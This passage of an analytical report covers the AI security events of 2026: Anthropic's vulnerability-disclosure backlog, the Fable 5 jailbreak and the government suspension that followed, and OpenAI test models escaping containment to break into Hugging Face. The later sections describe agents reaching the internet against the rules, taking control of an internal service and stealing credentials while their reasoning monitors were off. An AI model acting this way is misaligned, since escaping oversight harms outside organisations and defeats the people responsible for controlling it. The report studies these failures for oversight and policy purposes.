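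Cornelißen found that the 217 fixes in the ledger are among the 629 patches on the dashboard. The ledger probably lags behind because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details private for some time after a patch appears. If so, about 412 of the 4,866 apparently unrepaired flaws already have a patch. The lag would also explain VulnCheck's most damning figure, that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and November. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so its total rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

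The share of flaws fixed also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all 37,966 possible flaws, but maintainers did not know about most of those. The 629 patches are 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, which is twice the share in May but still low.

VulnCheck also seems to misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic was holding them back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the number mostly reflects untidy records. Garrity had better evidence that others were finding the same flaws in September, when he identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

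VulnCheck has better grounds for questioning what Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2 per cent means. The rate covers only the 17 per cent of possible flaws that outside firms have checked, and it includes real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

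Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 recent reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor, and has yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck attributes these reports to a newer service that skips human review, so they don't contradict the 94.2 per cent figure. They also show how much work the human reviewers had been saving him.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The ledger partly resolves this problem. Anthropic publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of each flaw's description so that outsiders can later confirm the company has not rewritten the description. They still have to trust Anthropic on how serious the unpublished flaws are.

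### Repair becomes the slow step

By Anthropic's own figures, maintainers are falling behind. Between 22 May and 2 November they patched 532 flaws, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. It would probably take less time than that, because some reports are mistaken or too trivial to need a patch. But maintainers had answered 91 per cent of the reports in May and only 71 per cent by November, which suggests that many were struggling even to read them.

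Checking is slow too. In the same period Claude produced about 14,900 new candidate flaws, and the outside firms reviewed about 4,500. A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw and judge how much damage it could do. A maintainer then has to fix it without breaking anything else. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that had already been patched, it leaves out the slowest cases and is too low. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

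AI can write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The flaws were complex, so the models may do better on routine ones.

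Organisations that own their code have moved much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, while testing Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations have paid staff who know the code and can approve a change. The low number of open-source patches is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, and most of its benefit may well come from repairs that only the partners can count.

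The contrast also helps explain why earlier, smaller tests did not expose the problem. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, mainly on software they could repair themselves. Those tests could show how well the model found flaws, but they put little strain on volunteer maintainers elsewhere. A few extra reports would not have strained them either, because maintainers fall behind only when more reports arrive each month than they can handle.

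Other companies and researchers besides Anthropic were also using AI to find flaws in the same projects and sending in reports. Each report may have been worth sending, but together they overwhelmed the people receiving them, a good example of Boudon's perverse effect. By late October, Stenberg's project had changed its rules because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, and it now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public.

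Early access revealed the bottleneck 45 days after the launch, before Anthropic had offered such a model to the public. A staged release should reveal problems that are common and quick to appear. In June, Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to repairing them, and it had already begun working with a foundation that helps maintainers process reports. The queue still roughly tripled afterwards.

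In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service sends reports directly to maintainers who sign up for it. *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic's explanation of the service, recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. This is sensible, but it does little to help the projects in the most trouble.

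### Was the 90-day deadline an error of habit?

Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. If a patch appears sooner, they wait about 45 more days so that users can install it. The deadline stops makers from ignoring reports, and it worked fairly well while finding flaws was slow.

Suppose a project's volunteers can repair four flaws a month and usually receive three reports, so they easily meet a 90-day deadline. If 30 reports arrive at once, they will have repaired only 12 after 90 days. Anthropic could then publish the other 18 and help attackers, or keep them secret and lose the pressure that the deadline was meant to create. Relying on the 90-day deadline because it worked before would fit what Merton called the error of habit.

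However, Anthropic had not followed the old procedure blindly. Garrity noted in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that its policy allowed a 14-day extension for maintainers who were making progress and other exceptions in extenuating circumstances. In September, Garrity thought the team had probably not anticipated how much human work the reports would need. But the April announcement had listed disclosure, the sorting of reports and automatic patching as subjects on which Anthropic hoped to make recommendations. Anthropic seems to have foreseen the kind of problem but underestimated its size, so the result was only partly unanticipated.

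The more harmful habit may have been to treat finding flaws as the scarce skill. Anthropic offered free model credits worth 25 times its donations to open-source security groups. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of that habit, because partners could also use their credits to write patches.

In May Anthropic replied that it was too early to judge, and it was right. The project was 45 days old, half the length of the deadline, and some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them. By November the argument from timing was much weaker. Every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was then more than 90 days old, and even if all 629 patches belonged to that first batch of 1,596, maintainers would have repaired less than 40 per cent of it. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the real limit is somewhat higher.)

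In practice, the deadline put little pressure on anyone. In June Garrity counted ten flaws still secret after 90 days, with 168 more due to pass 90 days within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret may well have been the right choice. A better rule might tie the number of reports to a project's capacity, so that volunteers who can repair four flaws a month receive the four worst. The rest would stay open to any attacker who found them independently, and nobody knows how often that happens.

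### Did the attacks come?

Anthropic warned in April that such abilities, without safeguards, could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". Like OpenAI in 2019, it didn't say how many attacks it expected or when. The danger also depended on attackers getting comparable models, so a few months without a rise in attacks while access was restricted would not have refuted the warning.

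The number of known flaws did rise sharply. Security organisations give each published vulnerability a CVE number and list it in a shared public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck also found that attackers were still using about 1.4 per cent of them.

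If attackers used 1.4 per cent of published flaws in both years, they would have used about 670 of those published in 2025 and about 1,400 of those published in 2026, with seven weeks of the year still to go. The number used would have roughly doubled along with the number published, so "only 1.4 per cent" is much less reassuring than it sounds.

Other counts suggest a smaller increase. Researchers at Talos, the security arm of the network company Cisco, found that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). If both figures are right, the share of published flaws added to that list fell by about a third. The government's list is narrower than VulnCheck's, which may explain much of the difference.

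The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is an awkward measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, doesn't calculate it, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without making any software less safe. Its count of exploited flaws also uses the date each flaw was listed, which can be long after the first attack. It seems safe to say that attackers used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, an increase of somewhere between a third and 100%. None of these figures measures the damage, since one flaw can let attackers into a single machine or into thousands.

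An incident in November shows how fast attackers now move. VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers, and set up decoy systems in seven countries to see who would attack them. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received CVE numbers (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

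The decoys held no real patients' records, so this is evidence of attempts rather than of harm to clinics. It also does not show that the attackers used AI, let alone Mythos Preview. But it is a reason to distrust the lower estimate of 37 per cent, because none of the OpenEMR flaws were on the government's list by early December.

### What early access did and did not cause

Glasswing's direct contribution to the flood of CVEs looks small. By 9 November VulnCheck had found 442 that credit Anthropic, about half a per cent of the year's total. This is a minimum, because partners can publish flaws in their own products without saying which model found them. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,415 flaws in October, up from about 100 a month before June, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,415 Mythos Preview found.

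A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the overall rise to AI tools in general. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing old backlogs, more advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub and the growing amount of software. Some increase was expected anyway. According to Computer Weekly, a forecast for 2026 had put the most likely total near 60,000, with a 10 per cent chance of more than 118,000.

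Attackers have used two of the 442 flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, one would expect about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20. The shortfall could mean that early access gave defenders time to patch. It could also mean that the flaws were less useful to attackers than Anthropic had suggested, or that attackers have not used them yet. As with GPT-2, a warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm, and there is no comparison group to tell the two apart.

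Anthropic could have created a comparison group by scanning a random half of the open-source projects first and the rest six months later. If attackers had then exploited fewer new flaws in the first half, that would have shown that the head start worked. Outside firms had checked only a sixth of the candidates by November, so most projects were waiting for reports anyway, and choosing at random which ones waited would have let Anthropic measure the effect of the delay.

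An easier study is still possible. Each entry in the ledger is dated, and Anthropic knows which flaws it has found but not yet reported, so it could count how many of those flaws other people report or exploit each month. If the rate is high, slowing the reports to spare maintainers would be dangerous. If it is low, the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were right.

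## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026: government response to warnings of danger

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model too dangerous for general release. By the end of June the US government had made the company switch off that model's two successors and had asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. A self-defeating prediction changes what people do and then fails. If the April warning led the government to act, Anthropic's forecast met the first condition, but separate evidence is needed to show that it then failed.

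### A voluntary order

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask officials whether an unreleased model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and then choose those partners with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The total wait before general release could be much longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners' access would come after the government's.

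An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The signed order expressly did not authorise requiring a licence to release a model.

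### Fable 5 and access by topic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to all customers on 9 June, before the framework existed. That day it also gave Project Glasswing's members Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

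Unlike trusted access, which restricts who may use a model, Fable 5 restricted what people could use it for. This let Anthropic offer almost the whole model to people who had no interest in hacking or viruses, without vetting them. But a classifier can't identify the user, so a hospital's security team would get the same weaker answers as a criminal. The average also hides large differences between users, because a biologist might lose access to Fable 5 in most sessions and a novelist in none.

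Most of the diverted sessions were probably harmless. If 5 per cent of sessions triggered the switch and one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, then even if the classifiers caught every attacker, 499 of every 500 diverted sessions would be harmless. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were likely to be benign, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It called this band of blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin.

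Anthropic had also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

### Three days later

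Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a narrower jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

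At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

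On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, after telling officials which customers would take part. The limits applied to all three models, including Sol, the most capable, and even Luna, the cheapest. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that about 20 customers were approved.

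| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | All customers | Glasswing members | Unreleased |
| 12 June, 10 pm | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | All customers, with cloud platforms following | Selected US organisations | About 20 customers |
| Later in July | All customers | Access still widening | Wider release |

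The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle with the government.

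### Did the April warning cause the shutdown?

The warning reached the government. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to make sure they were preparing for the risks from Mythos and similar models (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

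Such a quick reaction suggests that officials had heard the warning in private first. Sacks said much the same on a podcast in June, recalling that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically" said that he had created a cyber weapon, which "spiked the cortisol level". Sacks had an interest in blaming Anthropic for the government's alarm, but he also conceded that there was some truth in the warning. Merton's account requires only that a prediction reach people who can change the outcome, not the whole public, and this one reached the Treasury.

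Officials also used Mythos as a standard of comparison in later decisions. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, which would mean the work began in late April. After the shutdown, an administration official said that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's models*).

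The rival explanation is that Amazon's report prompted the directive, and the timing supports it. Officials heard about the jailbreak on a Thursday, acted the next day, and relented once Anthropic had blocked the technique. But the jailbreak can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, yet the government did not ban any of them. The government seems to have cared about this jailbreak because it bypassed the safeguards on a model that Anthropic had taught officials to fear.

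The GPT-5.6 preview supports the same conclusion, since OpenAI faced restrictions without any reported jailbreak of Sol. OpenAI said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while writing about a third as much text. A government worried about Mythos-level hacking would want to see such a model first. But Fable 5 had already put officials on alert by late June, so the two decisions aren't independent evidence.

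Distrust over who had access to Mythos probably also mattered. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A person close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

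This would explain why the directive applied only to foreigners. The jailbreak does not explain that, because it is just as useful to an American criminal. But export control may have been the fastest legal tool available to officials who wanted the model offline for everyone.

Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the directive. The restriction on OpenAI is some evidence for his denial, because the government had no comparable quarrel with that company. Still, OpenAI got a negotiated preview while Anthropic got 90 minutes, a difference that may be due partly to Fable 5 already being public and partly to bad relations.

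The most plausible account is that the April warning made officials treat Mythos-level models as a threat to national security, the access list damaged their trust in Anthropic, and Amazon's report gave them a reason to act that week. Without the warning, the two companies' engineers would probably have handled a minor jailbreak themselves.

Anthropic's forecast of more cyberattacks would have been self-defeating only if the government's reaction to it had prevented attacks. There is no sign that a 19-day suspension did so, especially when other models could do the tasks in Amazon's report. The warning did interfere with Anthropic's own plan to offer Mythos-level models to everyone once the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had foreseen that kind of intervention, since it had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but by its own account it did not foresee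 this directive, which it called a misunderstanding.

### Was the danger real?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It said the directive gave no details of the government's concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

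Many security experts agreed with the company. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said they concerned prompts meant to support defensive work. These judgments are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own tests, because Anthropic badly wanted its model back.

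The experts' support was slightly awkward for Anthropic. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic still maintained in its 30 June statement that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. If the signers were right, both the directive and some of the alarm in April were unnecessary.

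Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the directive. The government could have made a better argument than that a few known flaws were dangerous, which is that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within about two days of the launch, so a determined attacker with more time might get much further.

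How much the jailbreak should have worried officials depends on how often people find minor jailbreaks in sound systems. Suppose officials had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously weak, and that people would find a minor jailbreak in a weak system in its first days 90 per cent of the time. If they would find one in a sound system 60 per cent of the time, the discovery raises the chance of serious weakness only to 14 per cent. If they would find one in a sound system 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

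Anthropic's safety margin makes the first assumption more reasonable, because a system that blocks many harmless requests gives people many harmless ways to get past it. Anthropic had said before the directive that it expected some jailbreaks, but neither it nor the government had published a rule for telling a minor one from a serious one. Anthropic proposed a scale only afterwards and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak by how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. If the company and the government had agreed on such a scale before the launch, either would have found it much harder to fit its standard to the result it wanted.

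Two other pieces of evidence are hard to use. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Reports about the government's own testers also seem to conflict. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes as not good enough. Both accounts may be true if officials wanted even stronger safeguards.

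OpenAI stayed out of the argument over Fable 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said government control of access should not become the long-term default, because such control keeps the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI had accepted the preview as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that tests can't capture every way people might use such a capable model or combine it with other tools.

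### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure counts everyone who could use it, and far fewer may have tried it in three days. Most people who had tried it could go back to Opus 4.8, so their loss was the difference between the two models for 19 days. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had more trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every tool that might call the model, directly or indirectly, and reroute it.

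The suspension also limited what Anthropic could learn from general use. Without it, the company would have had 22 days of data by 1 July instead of three. If use was steady, that would have meant about seven times as many sessions. If none of them showed a particular rare harm, the highest plausible rate of that harm would have been about a seventh as large. Project Glasswing could not supply the missing data, because its members used a model without the cybersecurity safeguards, which most needed testing in ordinary use. Anthropic could still study the three days of use it had, because it kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

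Those three days were useful in at least one way, because Amazon found a weakness that Anthropic then repaired. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could reverse the release in less than five hours.

Defenders lost less during the suspension than headlines suggested. Fable 5 was already sending most cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Glasswing members lost Mythos 5, but Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview, a similar but more expensive model. Overseas members waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5 because the first approvals went only to American organisations.

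The fix may have hurt defenders more than the ban did. Moussouris had warned that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders, and Anthropic admitted that its new classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the return that Fable 5 restricted coding tasks more than before and blocked basic biology questions. Anthropic has not said how far the share of diverted sessions rose above the original figure of under 5 per cent.

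Nolan quotes Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, who feared that the directive would also discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had warned officials about its model and then lost it for 19 days, so another company might decide to tell them less. It is too early to tell whether any has, and such silence would be hard to detect.

### The rules that nobody has published

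The White House showed selected companies its vetting framework on 4 August but had no plans to make it public (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that even the range of models it covered was unclear. Participation is officially voluntary, but after June a developer has to consider what may happen if it declines, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description.

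On 30 September Google said it would restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and not release it to the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each held back a leading model. Google may have reached its own view of the danger, followed its competitors' example, or wanted to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. Even Google's managers might struggle to separate these motives, because a company that expects officials to object has good reason to be cautious whatever it thinks of the danger.

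The events of June fit the prediction that a developer with an immediate interest in a launch will seldom stop it unless someone else has the power to. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify withdrawing Fable 5, and withdrew the model only when the government forced it to. The company may well have been right about the jailbreak, but it was judging its own product while preparing to sell shares.

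The government has different interests. In the earlier example, a launch is worth $100 million and the feared harm is $1 billion. If the chance of harm is 2 per cent, the expected harm is $20 million, so the launch is worthwhile. Officials whom voters would blame for an attack but not thank for a useful chatbot still have a reason to block it. They also want American companies to stay ahead of China's, which gives them a reason to allow it. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may value early access to a hacking tool for reasons unrelated to public safety.

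In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic brought in an outside expert on software flaws to assess Amazon's concerns. Axios reports that the administration cast the expert as a "radical Democrat", a political label that has no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. Commercial interests are also at stake, since smaller developers fear that the framework will entrench the largest firms. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

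Government approval therefore corrects for the developer's interest but introduces new ones. Officials would be closer to the disinterested regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model if they had to apply a published threshold, give written reasons and meet a deadline, and if a court could review their decisions. The executive order supplies only a deadline of sorts, the 30-day limit on early access. Several bills before Congress would put powers to block dangerous models into law. A legal basis matters because the June directive stood on "very shaky legal ground", according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

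The framework's secrecy makes its fairness hard to check. The best evidence of fairness would be decisions that went against the government's preferences, such as prompt approval for a company it was fighting in court or a long delay for one it liked. The GPT-5.6 preview is a mild example of such a delay, since OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and still had to wait. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the wait was too long, too short or unnecessary.

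## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: harm during testing before release

On 26 June OpenAI began limiting GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers. About two weeks later, OpenAI models under internal evaluation, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was involved, so limiting customers could not have prevented the intrusion. Staged release is based on the assumption that a model does little harm until people outside the company can use it, and that assumption was wrong in this case.

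### A safety rule tied to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, put the assumption in writing. It required the company to reduce the risks of a model with "High" dangerous abilities before deploying it. It did not require the company to reduce the risks during development unless the model reached the next level, "Critical".

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. A requirement that takes effect at deployment never applies to such a model, however capable it is. Unreleased models can also be riskier than finished ones because they may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

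The damage was limited. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the models had obtained Hugging Face credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers' data was unaffected.

### Why the safeguards were off

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's products include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and if these had been on, the test would have measured them as much as the model. OpenAI wanted to know the most the model could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards for release. This is a sound reason to test without the classifiers, since a criminal may get past the safeguards.

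However, it is a reason to remove only the safeguards that would change the score. OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning and looked for signs of cheating, data theft or sabotage. Reading the reasoning does not stop a model from solving a problem, so OpenAI could have left this monitoring on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not run the monitors on these tests.

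According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and on its staff's everyday use of models, which it considered the riskiest work. It had some reason to be selective, since it now estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

Staff also believed that the environment would hold. OpenAI had tested it beforehand and still called it "highly isolated" in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access. The benefit of monitoring depends heavily on how likely containment is to fail, and seems small when failure is very unlikely. Suppose containment fails in one test in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. An unnoticed escape then happens once in 1,000 tests with monitoring and once in 100 without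 it. Relying on containment alone is also a bad idea in a hacking test, because testers ask the model to do its best to defeat computer security.

OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its ability to recognise such behaviour. A fairer trial would run the monitors from early July on a mixture of these tests and uneventful ones, and count false alarms as well as correct alerts.

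### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent reach the internet against the rules | Leaders who later handle the July outage do not learn what this means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
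| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Staff repair the service and resume the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face peaks | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests |
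| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the attack | It informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement | |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI, which had the models and their records, knew about the attack or that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had stopped the attack by the time it published its disclosure, but it still did not know which model the attacker had used, as Willison noted. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's delay at a week and calls the company's monitoring inadequate.

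OpenAI might have connected its agents to the intrusion without help. Its alert on 19 July was about activity inside its own network, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. But because Hugging Face had already investigated, it could immediately confirm that an attacker had taken two of those credentials and that one of OpenAI's internal addresses appeared in the evidence Hugging Face had collected. This fits the prediction that incident reporting helps most when different organisations hold different parts of the evidence.

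Victims of such intrusions do not always notice them. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, describes Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found three in which its models had reached real outside systems from test environments with faulty network isolation. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them.

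Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that reviewed 10,000 runs would have only a 19 per cent chance of finding an incident, so a developer can test extensively and still honestly believe that its models never get out.

### Ignorance of the models, error about the test

Some of the failure was due to ignorance. OpenAI ran the test because it did not know how well the models could hack. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that one can lose track of a particular ability. The company also did not know about several flaws in its software that the models later used. This was ignorance rather than chance, and OpenAI has since begun using its own models to look for such flaws.

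In December 2025, months before the intrusion, OpenAI warned that its new models would probably pose a high cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI also wrote that it expected "cyber misuse" to be possible with any leading model. The word "misuse" suggests that it had in mind a person using a model to attack somebody. Classifiers and vetted access are reasonable precautions against such a person, but they do little to stop a model from attacking an outside company while staff are testing it. OpenAI had foreseen the models' hacking ability fairly well, but had not foreseen that the harm could start inside its own tests.

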